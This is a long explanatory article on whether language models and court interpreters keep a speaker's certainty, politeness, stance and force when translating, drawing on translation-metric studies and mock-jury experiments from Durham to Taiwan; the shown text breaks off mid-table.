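# Testing whether language models carry meaning and stance faithfully across languages

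## What a faithful translation has to keep besides the facts

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now use these models to translate letters, news, medical notes and legal papers, and to answer questions in dozens of languages. Researchers testing machine translation have mostly checked whether the output gets the facts right and reads well. Fewer studies examine what else a text conveys, such as how sure, angry or polite the writer sounds and whose side the writer is on. Related studies test whether a model's own opinions change when the same question is asked in a different language.

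Suppose that a Spanish-speaking witness, close to tears, tells a court: "Creo que fue ese desgraciado el que empujó a mi hermano, ¡Dios mío!" A close English version would be "I think it was that bastard who pushed my brother, my God!" An interpreter or a model might also produce one of these:

- "It was that bastard who pushed my brother, my God!"
- "I believe it was that contemptible individual who pushed my brother."
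- "I think it was that poor devil who pushed my brother, my God!"

Each version has the same propositional content, which is that a particular man pushed the witness's brother. Propositional content is what a sentence states as fact, apart from its tone and degree of certainty. Someone who checked only the facts would accept every version, but a jury could form quite different views of the witness depending on which one it was given.

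### Certainty, register, stance and force

The version that begins "It was that bastard" lacks "I think". That phrase is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, and without it the text has more expressed certainty: it sounds surer. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied this change in English texts that models had reworded in English. They contrast "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with "we conclude that X causes Y". If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

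δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text),

so that a positive δ means the new text sounds surer than the old one. The definition works equally well for a translation.

Expressed certainty is separate from truth, since the witness may sound sure and be wrong. It is also separate from calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. A translator should not improve the accuracy or the calibration of the original. If the witness was overconfident in Spanish, a faithful English version is overconfident too.

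The "contemptible individual" version keeps the hedge and the hostility, but it loses the outburst and uses formal vocabulary. This is a change of register, which Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) define as the level of formality of speech. Here the word also covers politeness and emotional intensity. Japanese builds part of register into its grammar. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, repeats the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example that "Today is Saturday" can end in the plain *da*, the polite *desu* or the very formal *degozaimasu*, depending on the listener and the setting, without changing the factual content.

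These properties are easier to separate in a definition than in a sentence. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, give pairs of English sentences with the same content and different style. On their politeness scale from 0 to 1, "This has already been debated to death" gets 0.024 and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" gets 0.465. The politer sentence also contains a hedge, "I believe". A translator who drops it changes both certainty and politeness, and a test that measures only one of them will miss the change in the other.

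The "poor devil" version makes a different mistake. *Desgraciado* can mean an unfortunate person or a scoundrel, and the translator chose the first meaning, so the witness now seems to pity the accused. This changes the stance, which is the position a text takes towards its subject (for, against or neutral). Unlike sentiment, which is the positive or negative feeling in the language, stance always has a target. The translation keeps all the distress and negative sentiment of the original and changes only the witness's attitude to the accused.

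Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled more than 4,000 tweets separately for stance and sentiment. One example, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup," expresses a favourable opinion of Bush, but a reader can infer that the writer is probably against Donald Trump. They found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps to predict its stance but is not enough to determine it. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey of later work, makes the same distinction. Mohammad and colleagues also warn that a writer is not necessarily neutral just because a text contains no clues for or against. Fewer than 1% of their tweets gave positive evidence of neutrality. A translation that loses the clues to an author's position therefore leaves the reader unable to tell where the author stands, rather than making the text balanced.

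Argumentative force is how strongly a text pushes its reader towards a conclusion. "Only thirty people fell ill" and "as many as thirty people fell ill" give the same number, but the first makes it seem small and the second makes it seem large. Force can also change while stance stays the same. A witness who says "It was that bastard" is no more hostile than one who says "I think it was that bastard", but the first statement supports the prosecution more strongly.

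### The same device or the same effect

A translator can preserve a hedge or a polite form in two ways. Formal equivalence keeps the same kind of device in the same place as in the source. Effect equivalence gives the translation's readers the same impression that the source gives its own. The distinction goes back to the linguist Eugene Nida, who wrote largely about Bible translation and called the second kind "dynamic" equivalence. *Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964) illustrates the difference with a line from Paul's letter to the Romans. A formally equivalent version tells the congregation to greet one another with a "holy kiss", perhaps with a footnote explaining the custom. J. B. Phillips tried to preserve the effect instead and wrote "a hearty handshake all around".

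The two aims conflict sharply over the Japanese phrase *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, which people say when they meet a new colleague, join a class or write a New Year's card. In *Yoroshiku Onegaishimasu and Japanese Politeness Orientation*, Kamimura (2011) describes teaching from a textbook that translated it as "I'm glad to meet you" and glossed it literally as "please favor me". The phrase is a direct request, and Kamimura argues that it is polite because it puts the listener in the higher position, as someone able to look after others. An English speaker who opened a business meeting with "please take care of me" would sound very odd. "Nice to meet you" is as routine in English as the original is in Japanese, but it loses the request and the humility.

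A translator who chooses to preserve the phrase's effect still has to decide what that effect was. Matsumoto treats the phrase as an imposition, but a polite one. Haugh reports an objection from Barbara Pizziconi, who sees the phrase as a ritual for settling who is the patron and who is the client, and denies that it is really a request. Haugh thinks the speaker is acknowledging the other person's place in relation to her own. A translator could reasonably choose different English words for each reading.

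Formal equivalence can also fail in the other direction. Havaldar and colleagues describe an American who refers to her professor by his first name and means to be polite. The model keeps the first name in the Japanese translation, and the Japanese reader finds the message slightly rude.

Not everyone accepted Nida's preference for effect. According to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), the translation scholar Peter Newmark objected that the theory gave too much weight to readers at the author's expense. He wanted translations of expressive writing to stay close to the original even where readers might not understand them. Other critics reject the idea of equivalence itself. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, cite Mary Snell-Hornby's complaint that it is imprecise and implies a symmetry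 between languages that does not exist. They prefer to judge a translation by whether it serves its purpose. This seems right for an advertisement, but it helps less with testimony. The purpose there is to let a jury judge the witness for itself, which still leaves the question of what the translation should preserve.

Courts ask for both formal and dynamic equivalence. The Washington Courts manual tells interpreters not to add "I think" or "probably" if the witness did not say it, and to keep false starts because they carry information about the speaker's certainty. TAJIT's *Code of Ethics*, which binds members of a Texas association of court interpreters and translators, requires them to convey all hedges, false starts and repetitions. These rules demand formal equivalence, but the Washington manual also says jurors should get the same impression as if the witness had testified in English.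 For obscenities, it recommends the closest "dynamic equivalent", since a word-for-word version may be meaningless or funny. An interpreter can meet both demands only where a hedge has the same effect on listeners in the two languages.

### The model as carrier and as speaker

Language models translate other people's words, such as testimony, and also give their own answers to moral and political questions. Researchers test both roles for invariance by checking whether a property that should stay the same when the language changes does so.

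For the carrier, Havaldar and colleagues write the condition as

C₁(x) = C₂(T(x)) for every text x,

where T is the translator, C₁ measures a property such as politeness in the source language, and C₂ measures the same property in the target language. They trained a separate measuring model for each language on texts that native speakers had rated. Their condition is therefore one of effect equivalence, because each text gets the score that its own readers would be likely to give it. If C₁ and C₂ simply counted hedges, the same equation would express formal equivalence.

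No translator meets the condition for every text, so researchers need a way to summarise the failures. Havaldar and colleagues use the correlation between the scores before and after translation. This shows whether the politest originals became the politest translations, but the correlation would still be perfect if a model made every text ruder by the same amount.

*Biases in Translation* (Shafiabadi and Yvon, 2026) also treats the preservation of stance as an invariance problem, and adapts statistical tests that can detect such one-sided changes. One of them, McNemar's test, uses only the texts whose label changed. Suppose 20 of 200 articles change sides in translation. If ten move from "for" to "against" and ten move the other way, the errors are scattered. If eighteen move to "against" and two to "for", there is a directional shift, and someone who reads many such translations will get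 a skewed picture of what the writers think.

For the speaker, the condition is that an answer should not depend on the language of the question:

A(q) = A(T(q)),

where q is a question, T(q) its translation and A the position the model takes in its answer. Cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in every language tested. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ask models to agree or disagree with the same political statements in five languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the idea to social stereotypes, using test items in English and in seven other languages. On one item, every model leaned strongly one way in English; after translation the preference held in some languages and reversed in others.

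A changed answer does not by itself show that the language was responsible, because models sometimes change their answers when a question is merely reworded. *Lost in Translation* therefore includes rewordings of the items within English as a control. A translated question also has to be shown to be faithful to the original before it can be used to test whether a model's own answers stay consistent across languages. If the Hindi version of a political statement is more forceful than the English one, a model may disagree with it for that reason alone.

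A model that breaks the condition has failed as a carrier, but whether it has failed as a speaker is debatable. A carrier that tones down an angry complaint is wrong because the original fixes what the translation should be. For speakers, Weeber and colleagues start from surveys in which political opinions differ between societies, and a developer might want a model to reflect the views common among the speakers of each language. But the language of a question is a poor guide to the society it comes from, since the same Spanish question can come from Madrid or Lima.

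### How models translate and how researchers score the result

A user asks a language model for a translation with a written instruction, called a prompt. The prompt that Havaldar and colleagues used named the two languages but gave no instructions about tone. A prompt can also specify the translation's purpose, audience and register, as Kayano and Sugawara's did for investor documents from 33 Japanese companies. Experts and users both preferred the results to the companies' official English versions, although the output of a conventional translation system got a better automatic score.

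The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which counts how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference translation and penalizes translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is the close version of the Spanish testimony, with capitals and punctuation ignored. "It was that bastard who pushed my brother, my God!" scores 82 out of 100, because every run of words matches and it loses points only for having ten words instead of twelve. "Oh God, I believe the one who shoved my brother was that bastard" keeps the hedge, the anguish and the hostility, but it scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, and in practice people smooth out such zeros for single sentences, but the score still rewards matching words.

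*Beyond BLEU* (2026) measures the problem on a larger scale. Among translations with the same content but different wording, BLEU scores varied by 7.7 points, nearly half of the 16.5-point gap between those translations and translations of unrelated sentences. On pairs of sentences that people had graded for closeness of meaning, BLEU rose only from 9 at the lowest grade to 14 at the highest. An alternative metric, which generates questions from the reference and scores the translation on them, rose from 9 to 72. It measures content much better, but it can detect a missing "I think" only if one of the questions is about how sure the witness was.

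COMET is a neural network that learned from human ratings of translation quality, and it compares a translation with both the source and a reference. CometKiwi does the same without a reference. GEMBA prompts a language model to rate the translation. All three can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would score low. Kayano and Sugawara associate BLEU with formal equivalence and COMET with equivalence of meaning, and neither measures the impression a text makes. Havaldar and colleagues found that high scores from CometKiwi and GEMBA did not correspond to well-preserved style.

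Back-translation avoids comparing texts in different languages. A system translates a text into another language and back, and the researcher compares the result with the original, which can be done with the same instrument for both texts. Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues do this with English texts and eight other languages in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*. The drawback is that either translation may have dropped a missing hedge, and the second may restore something that was missing from the foreign version.

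Many recent studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. Belem and colleagues gave their judge an original and a rewritten text, labelled only A and B, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale which one conveyed the main finding with greater certainty. Because LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first, the researchers asked again with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts. They compared the judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The judge's correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual.

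The judge is therefore at least as good as one typical rater, but this is a modest standard because the raters agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Belem and colleagues limit the claim to pairs of texts that make the same underlying point, and say that other uses would need their own validation. Comparing a Spanish sentence with an English one is one of those other uses, because a judge may read hedges more accurately in one language than in the other.

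## How speech style and interpretation change a witness's credibility

Court interpreters had to decide how to handle a witness's "I think" long before language models could translate it. Researchers who study court interpreting separate the content of testimony from its manner, which includes hedges, fillers, register and discourse markers (words such as "well" or "now" that organize talk without adding a fact). Since the 1970s, they have run experiments on how changes in manner affect what listeners think of the witness. The earliest experiments used only English, and they still give the clearest evidence that manner matters.

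### The Duke experiments

In the summer of 1974, a team from Duke University recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, producing more than 150 hours of tape. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *The Power of Language*, describe a recurring style in the testimony. Witnesses who spoke this way used many hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms ("sir", "please") and intensifiers ("very", "definitely"), and they often made statements with the rising tone of a question. Intensifiers normally strengthen a claim, but the researchers argued that a witness who uses them all the time seems not to mean what she says when she leaves them out.

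Poor and uneducated witnesses used the style most, and women used it more than men. Expert witnesses of both sexes and well-educated men in white-collar jobs used it little. The team called it "powerless", after the social position of the people who spoke it, and called the plainer alternative "powerful". In one example, a lawyer asks how long the witness waited for an ambulance. The powerless answer begins, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," and the powerful one begins, "Twenty minutes."

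Recordings of real trials cannot show how style affects a jury, because a witness who hedges may also be less sure of the facts or have a weaker story. The team needed the same story in two styles, so they used matched guise, a method the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues had used in Montreal in 1960. Lambert's team recorded bilingual people giving the same information once in English and once in French, and asked listeners to rate the speakers. The listeners rated the same speaker lower on most traits in French than in English. Since the speaker and the content stay the same, a difference in the ratings must come from the language or the style.

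For their test, the Duke researchers took a woman's powerless testimony from a manslaughter trial and turned the case into a civil suit. A car had collided with an ambulance, the patient inside had died, and the witness was a neighbour who had been riding with the patient. Actors recorded the testimony in its original style and then again without most of the powerless features, with hedges cut from 22 to 2, hesitations from 73 to 13 and intensifiers from 35 to none. The team then recorded both versions again with a male witness.

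Ninety-six undergraduates at the University of North Carolina each heard one of the four tapes, assigned at random, and rated the witness on a scale from −5 to +5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating of the witness | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
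| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerless witness did worse on every question. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if speech style had no effect. The tenth, in how convincing the woman was, narrowly missed. The students thought the powerless witnesses were much less intelligent and competent, but did not take them for liars, since their truthfulness ratings stayed well above zero.

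The experiment has limits that matter for translation. The team removed all the features together, so the experiment cannot show whether the hedges, the hesitations or the intensifiers lowered the ratings. The powerless tapes also ran about two minutes longer. The participants were students who answered alone, whereas a real jury is more varied and discusses the case. Conley and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite other research in which jurors' first individual opinions largely predicted the group's verdict.

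Warning participants about speech styles, as a judge might warn a jury, did not significantly reduce the effect. The team repeated the experiment with three sets of instructions. One group heard the standard charge about judging witnesses. A second also heard that people speak in different styles because of background or habit. A third heard all of this and a specific warning that some cautious people habitually say "I think" or "It seems to me". With the standard charge, the male witness's average rating for convincingness was 3.95 in the powerful style and 1.74 in the powerless style. With the most specific warning, the ratings were 2.76 and 0.19, a slightly wider gap.

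In a separate experiment the team tested what they called hypercorrect speech, in which a witness tries to speak more formally than he can manage. They had noticed it in an assistant ambulance attendant who said "seventy-two hours" instead of "three days", called an unconscious person "comatose" and said he was "not cognizant" of things he had forgotten. Students who heard an actor testify in this style rated him 2.05 for convincingness and −0.09 for competence, compared with 3.19 and 2.19 for the same testimony in ordinary formal English.

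Listeners also seem to consider who is responsible for a witness's style. In another of the Duke experiments, some participants heard a witness give long narrative answers, and others heard the same evidence in fragments, with the lawyer asking a question for each piece. Participants often rated the witness higher when the answers were narrative. Further analysis suggested that they inferred the lawyer's opinion of the witness from the style of questioning and adjusted their own opinion to match. Responsibility for style is much harder to judge when there is an interpreter, because a juror who does not know the witness's language cannot tell whether a hedge came from the witness or the interpreter.

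### Interpreted witnesses

The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson applied the method to court interpreting in her book *The Bilingual Courtroom*, first published in 1990. She recorded more than a hundred hours of Spanish and English proceedings in American courts and noticed that interpreters often changed the manner of testimony. She then tested some of these changes on mock jurors, volunteers who play the part of a jury.

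Berk-Seligson kept the witness's Spanish the same and varied only the interpreter's English. Unlike the Duke team, she changed one feature at a time. In the hedging experiment, the Spanish testimony contained many hedges, which one English interpretation kept and the other left out. Mock jurors, some of whom knew Spanish, heard one of the two versions and rated how convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy the witness was.

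Hedging hurt the witness, as the Duke results would predict, but politeness helped. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002), Berk-Seligson reports that an interpreter can change what mock jurors think of a witness by altering how polite the witness sounds. According to Hale's summary in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, the mock jurors as a whole gave higher ratings on all four qualities when the interpretation kept the polite forms. The change can be as small as "No, sir" in place of "No".

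Hyperformal English, meaning English that is more formal than the witness's Spanish, also helped. *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions* (Tang, 2023) reports that Berk-Seligson's mock jurors again rated the witness higher on all four qualities. The book also covers active and passive verbs ("the car hit him" and "he was hit by the car"). Mock jurors generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter put their testimony into the passive, according to the Open University course *Exploring languages and cultures*, which draws on a law review article, *Protecting the rights of linguistic minorities* (Grabau and Gibbons, 1996). A passive sentence can leave out who did what, so the witnesses may have sounded evasive.

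The results for politeness and formality are puzzling because the Duke team had counted polite forms as part of the powerless style, and their overly formal witness had done badly. Tang notes that another report from the same project, by Erickson and colleagues in 1978, even listed bookish grammar among the powerless features.

The conflict over politeness mostly disappears because the two versions of the Duke tapes differed in much more than politeness. The woman said "sir" three times in the powerless version and never in the powerful one, but the powerful version also left out 20 hedges, 60 hesitations and 35 intensifiers. The difference in her ratings is therefore almost no evidence of the effect of "sir", which could have helped her a little while everything else hurt her. Berk-Seligson varied only politeness, so her study is better evidence of its effect.

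The results for formality are also compatible. The researchers compared the Duke witness, who tried to sound educated and got it wrong, with a man who spoke correct formal English, and the students preferred the formal man. Their low ratings for the hypercorrect witness show that listeners dislike failed formality, but an interpreter who raises the register of testimony usually does it competently. Conley and colleagues think that jurors guess a witness's background and react badly when he speaks above it. Jurors probably expect an interpreter, as a court professional, to sound formal, so her English may not provoke this reaction. That is only a guess, but it would explain why the same register could hurt a witness in his own voice and help him in an interpreter's.

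An interpreter's mistakes can therefore help a witness. The translation that turned *desgraciado* into "contemptible individual" was unfaithful, but judging by these results, it might well make the witness seem more intelligent.

### Listeners who know both languages

Unlike the other mock jurors, Berk-Seligson's Spanish speakers gave the witness about the same ratings whether or not the interpreter kept the hedges. Berk-Seligson suggested that hedging is more acceptable in Spanish-speaking cultures. If so, an interpreter who faithfully repeats every hedge makes the witness sound less credible in English than she did to people who understood her Spanish.

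Hale, an interpreting researcher in Australia, has a simpler explanation. These listeners could understand the witness's Spanish, which was the same on both recordings, and may have ignored the interpreter. She raises a related doubt about the politeness experiment, in which the Spanish speakers rated the polite version higher for competence and intelligence but not for convincingness or trustworthiness. They could hear when the interpreter dropped a polite form, and may have been rating the interpreter's competence instead of the witness's.

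Hale avoided this problem in a 2004 study that used testimony from four Spanish-speaking witnesses in Australian courts. Spanish speakers heard only the original Spanish. English speakers heard one of three English versions: what the interpreter had said in court, a polished version without any powerless features, or an accurate version that imitated the style of the Spanish as closely as possible. She varied the powerless features as a group because she thinks a witness's ratings depend on the total number of these features in the testimony.

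The polished version got significantly better ratings than all the others for credibility, competence and intelligence, as in the Duke experiments. Three of the four court interpreters had also improved their witness's ratings, especially for credibility. The fourth had lowered them by adding hesitant features and bad grammar that were not in the Spanish. English speakers rated the accurate version almost the same as Spanish speakers rated the original Spanish.

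For these witnesses, an interpretation with formal equivalence also came close to equivalence of effect. This is good news for courts that demand both, and it counts against the idea that Spanish speakers are more tolerant of hedges. But the similar averages are limited evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference and two groups from different cultures may use a rating scale differently. Hale asks for larger samples and other pairs of languages.

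It is also unclear whether listeners react to the presence of an interpreter who changes nothing. In *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter*, 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers heard interviews with a child of seven and an adolescent of 14. The half who heard the interviews through an interpreter perceived the witnesses differently from the other half, even though the translation was verbatim. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* compared video testimony that a defendant gave in English with testimony he gave through an interpreter, and did not find the expected difference in how mock jurors saw him. The witnesses in these studies were very different, so the results need not conflict. But to measure the effect of a dropped hedge, researchers should compare two interpreted versions, as Berk-Seligson did, because comparing an interpreted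 witness with one who speaks English would combine the effect of the hedge with any effect of the interpreter's presence.

### Verdicts and sentences

A lower rating for intelligence matters more if it can change the outcome of a case. Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, asked Hispanic jurors for a verdict after they heard a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation. In each language, he hedged and hesitated in some versions and not in others.

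The proportion of guilty verdicts did not depend on the language of the testimony. But among jurors who heard the interpreted witness, 47% convicted the defendant when the witness spoke without hedges and hesitations, and 34% when he used them. The witness was testifying for the prosecution, so his hesitant style helped the defendant. If an interpreter removed the hedges and hesitations from such a witness's Spanish testimony, and these percentages carried over to real trials, 13 more jurors in every hundred would vote to convict on evidence with the same content.

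The effect also depended on whether English or Spanish was the juror's dominant language. The 13-point difference is an average over people who reacted differently, so applying it to every jury would be a mistake. Berk-Seligson's results were similar in one respect, as the response to hedging also varied with the languages the listener knew.

Interpreters can also change a verdict through their choice of nouns and verbs. In Japan, ordinary citizens have sat as lay judges alongside professional judges in serious criminal trials since 2009. Tang describes two experiments that the Japanese researcher Mizuno published in 2018, in which mock lay judges heard different interpretations of a defendant's words. In the first, most of the mock judges felt that the defendant was more guilty when the interpretation used words with incriminating connotations than when it used neutral expressions. In the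 second, the mock judges were more inclined to believe that the defendant was remorseful when the interpretation adjusted his words to Japanese culture to convey his remorse than when it did not. An interpreter's choice between formal and effect equivalence can therefore change how remorseful a defendant seems, and perhaps his sentence.

### An experiment in Taiwan

Taiwan introduced a similar system in January 2023. Six citizen judges sit with three professional judges in trials for the most serious crimes, and together they decide guilt and sentence. Many foreign defendants in Taiwan are migrant workers, and Tang wanted to know whether an interpreter's style would affect how citizen judges treated them.

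Her mock defendant was a Vietnamese man who had killed someone while driving drunk. She adapted his testimony from the transcript of a mock trial at the Taipei District Court, and had an experienced court interpreter translate it into Vietnamese and then play the interpreter. The defendant spoke in the powerless style in both recordings, but the interpreter's Mandarin contained 16 hedges and 14 hesitations in one and none in the other. The powerless interpretation was thus the faithful one, and the powerful interpretation improved on what he had said.

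Tang randomly assigned 30 people to each of the two recordings. They rated the defendant from 1 to 5. Those who heard the powerful interpretation gave him an average of 3.57 for trustworthiness and 3.73 for convincingness, compared with 3.30 and 3.47 from those who heard the powerless one. The powerful group rated his intelligence lower, at 3.63 compared with 3.73. All 60 participants found him guilty. Four in the powerful group and six in the powerless group chose life imprisonment. Among the others, the average suggested sentence was 8.19 years for those who heard the powerful interpretation and 8.38 for those who heard the powerless one.

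None of these differences between the groups was statistically significant. The average suggested sentences differed by about ten weeks, while individual suggestions ranged from five to 15 years. Tang nevertheless concludes, partly from interviews, that the interpreter's style affects how jurors see the defendant. Three people in the powerless group told her that the defendant's way of speaking had made them doubt him, and nobody in the powerful group did. Those comments show that some listeners noticed the hedges and held them against the defendant, but not that the hedges changed the ratings of the group as a whole.

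Concluding that style had no effect would be equally wrong. The difference in convincingness was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If the true effect is that size, an experiment needs roughly 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Tang had 30. Her two recordings also differed much less than the Duke tapes. In the powerless version at Duke, the woman used 138 hedges, hesitations and similar features in nine and a half minutes, compared with 17 in the powerful version. Tang's interpreter used 30 in a recording of 13 or 14 minutes, most of which was other people talking.

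The choice of case probably weakened the effect further. The defendant admitted the crime, so his credibility had little bearing on the verdict, and Tang notes that many people in Taiwan have strong feelings about drunk driving. When participants explained a harsh sentence, they most often mentioned the seriousness of the offence. Among those who gave a fixed number of years, people who found the defendant less trustworthy tended to suggest longer sentences, but the correlation was only −0.31, which means trustworthiness accounted for about a tenth of the variation in sentences. The participants were also Tang's friends and relatives and people they had referred to her. Almost nine in ten had a university degree, compared with about half of Taiwan's population.

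### Trusting an interpreter nobody can check

The participants' opinions of the interpreter may be the most useful part of Tang's study. She asked everyone to judge the interpreter's performance, although most could not understand Vietnamese. Twenty-three people in the powerful group and 20 in the powerless group judged it positively. The other 17 were neutral, and nobody was negative.

The two groups praised opposite things. Many who heard the powerful interpretation liked that the interpreter was impartial and showed no emotion, which they considered right for a courtroom. One compared her to film subtitles, which do not get bigger when a character is angry. Many who heard the powerless interpretation liked that she had conveyed the defendant's tone of voice. Six people in the powerful group called her faithful, even though she had left out all his hedges and hesitations.

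A few listeners did suspect a problem. A woman in the powerful group heard emotion in the defendant's Vietnamese but none in the Mandarin, and worried that this would count against him. In the powerless group, several people noticed the repeated "probably" and could not tell whether the defendant was unsure of his memory or the interpreter was unsure of her translation. One of them still judged her performance positively because he trusted the judicial system that had supplied her. Listeners wondered whether the interpreter was competent when her interpretation was faithful, which gives an interpreter who cares about her reputation a reason to leave the hedges out.

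Checking the interpretation after the trial is difficult too. In Taiwan the court transcript contains only the interpreter's Mandarin, and in the United States the record of interpreted proceedings is only in English. Tang describes a 2022 case in which someone who doubted an interpretation asked a Taipei court for the audio recording of the hearing. The court refused because the applicant had not specified what was missing from the transcript.

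## What interpreters change in testimony, and whether machines may do the job

A recording of both languages can show what an interpreter changed, which a transcript of her English alone cannot. For her 2004 study, Hale compared 1,379 answers that Spanish-speaking witnesses gave in 17 Australian court cases with the interpreters' English. The comparison, which she made before playing different English versions to mock jurors, shows what interpreters do to testimony when nobody has asked them to change it.

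### Fewer hedges, more hesitations

The English answers had considerably fewer hedges, fillers and discourse markers than the Spanish ones, as well as fewer repetitions and fewer backtrackings, where a speaker abandons a phrase and starts again. But they had considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors. In a review of Hale's book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, Angermeyer (2005) says the interpreters' own hesitations often came from the difficulty of the task. On average, the interpreters' English had no more powerless features than the witnesses' Spanish.

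An average like that can miss a real change. If an interpreter turns "I think it was that bastard" into "It was, uh, that bastard", each version has one powerless feature. But the interpreter has removed the witness's hedge and added a hesitation, so the jury hears a firm accusation from someone who seems nervous.

Some interpreters regularly added powerless features, some regularly dropped them, and others did both without any clear pattern. Hale concluded that they were not systematically trying to copy the witness's style. In an earlier article, *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?*, Hale (2002) also found that interpreters tended to get the content right but to "constantly alter the style of testimony", which helped some witnesses and harmed others.

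Berk-Seligson's American recordings show the opposite pattern for hedges. She studied 27 witnesses and six interpreters, who tended to add hedges, polite forms and hesitations. When one defendant said "Es una casa chica" ("It's a small house"), the interpreter said "Well, it's a small house." Human interpreters therefore have no single bias that a machine could be compared with. Angermeyer also complains that Hale did not test for statistical significance, and doubts her book's claim that the results apply to every pair of languages.

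Interpreters also change lawyers' questions. In 1,957 questions interpreted by 13 people, Hale found that the interpreters left out the tag (the "didn't you?" at the end of a question) 52% of the time. Gallai (2013) reports in *Understanding Discourse Markers in Interpreter-Mediated Police Interviews* that Hale also found 27 cross-examination questions that began with "well", and that the interpreters translated the word in only eight. A lawyer who begins "Well, you were yelling and screaming at this stage" is contradicting the witness's last answer. Without the "well", the witness may not notice the challenge and may answer differently.

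But some of these omissions were correct. An English tag with a falling tone can express sarcastic suspicion, and Hale argues that any Spanish tag would make the question sincere. She recommends dropping the tag and starting the Spanish question with "Así que" ("So"). A researcher who only counted missing tags would mark this translation as an error, although its effect is closer to that of the original.

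### Time pressure and choice

Court interpreters have a few seconds to produce each sentence, so they may drop hedges just for lack of time. Lee (2011), in *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting*, examined this by comparing interpreted courtroom examinations with translations by experienced conference interpreters and translators. The material included hesitations, repetitions, incoherent passages and non-standard language. Lee concluded that time pressure and differences between the languages both limit how much of a speaker's style an interpreter can keep.

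Hale's book contains some evidence that haste is not the whole explanation. She asked 11 interpreters whom she had not recorded in court to translate lawyers' questions and witnesses' answers in writing. They kept more of the tags and discourse markers than the interpreters in court had, but still left out many of the witnesses' powerless features, which they could see on the page. Most of the 11 had university training in interpreting, and Hale had taught many of them. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that some interpreters regard a witness's "um" or "I think" as clutter.

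A language model that translates a written transcript does not face this time pressure. It could do better than a person if haste caused most of the omissions. But if translators drop these features out of habit, a model trained on their translations may have learned the habit too.

Angermeyer questions whether interpreters should copy a powerless style. Hale wants them to perform like actors and reproduce the witness's register, including grammatical errors. Angermeyer replies that listeners who think a hesitant speaker is less intelligent are relying on a stereotype, and that interpreters should not help them apply it. He adds that some of the Spanish "errors" Hale found are normal in non-standard varieties of the language.

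This is a good argument against inventing bad grammar in English. It is a much weaker argument against keeping hedges, because "I think" may accurately reflect how sure the witness is, and an interpreter who removes it makes her testimony stronger than what she said. Polishing also doesn't always help the vulnerable party, since a smoother prosecution witness can hurt the defendant, as in the experiment by Hosch and colleagues.

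### How to score manner

To compare interpreters with each other or with a machine, researchers need a score for how much of the speaker's manner is preserved. *Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) developed one for 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters in Australia. The interpreters worked over Zoom on a simulated trial in which a Mandarin speaker was accused of drug trafficking. Actors played the judge and the lawyers, and the script had 50 turns, about half of them in cross-examination.

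Yi and colleagues randomly assigned each interpreter to one of four conditions in a 2×2 design. Half of the interpreters worked consecutively, speaking after each turn had ended, and half worked simultaneously, speaking while they listened. Within each half, some had sound only and others had sound and video.

The scoring took four steps.

1. The researchers marked the features of manner in the original speech. In the lawyers' English these included discourse markers such as "so" and "now". In the defendant's Mandarin they included particles such as 吧 (*ba*), which can soften a statement. The researchers also marked fillers, hedges, emotional or vulgar expressions and changes in politeness. They counted a discourse marker or particle only where it did something relevant to the evidence.
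2. Two trained raters compared each feature with the interpreter's version, using the recording and the transcript, and gave it one of three grades: accurate, partial, or omitted or distorted.
3. Where the raters disagreed, the researchers settled the grade by going back to the criteria.
4. They weighted the grades, added them up and divided by the number of features that the interpreter had had the chance to convey.

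Suppose that the defendant says "我觉得他知道" ("I think he knew"). The hedge is 我觉得, and the interpreter might render the sentence in any of these ways:

| English version | Grade for 我觉得 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
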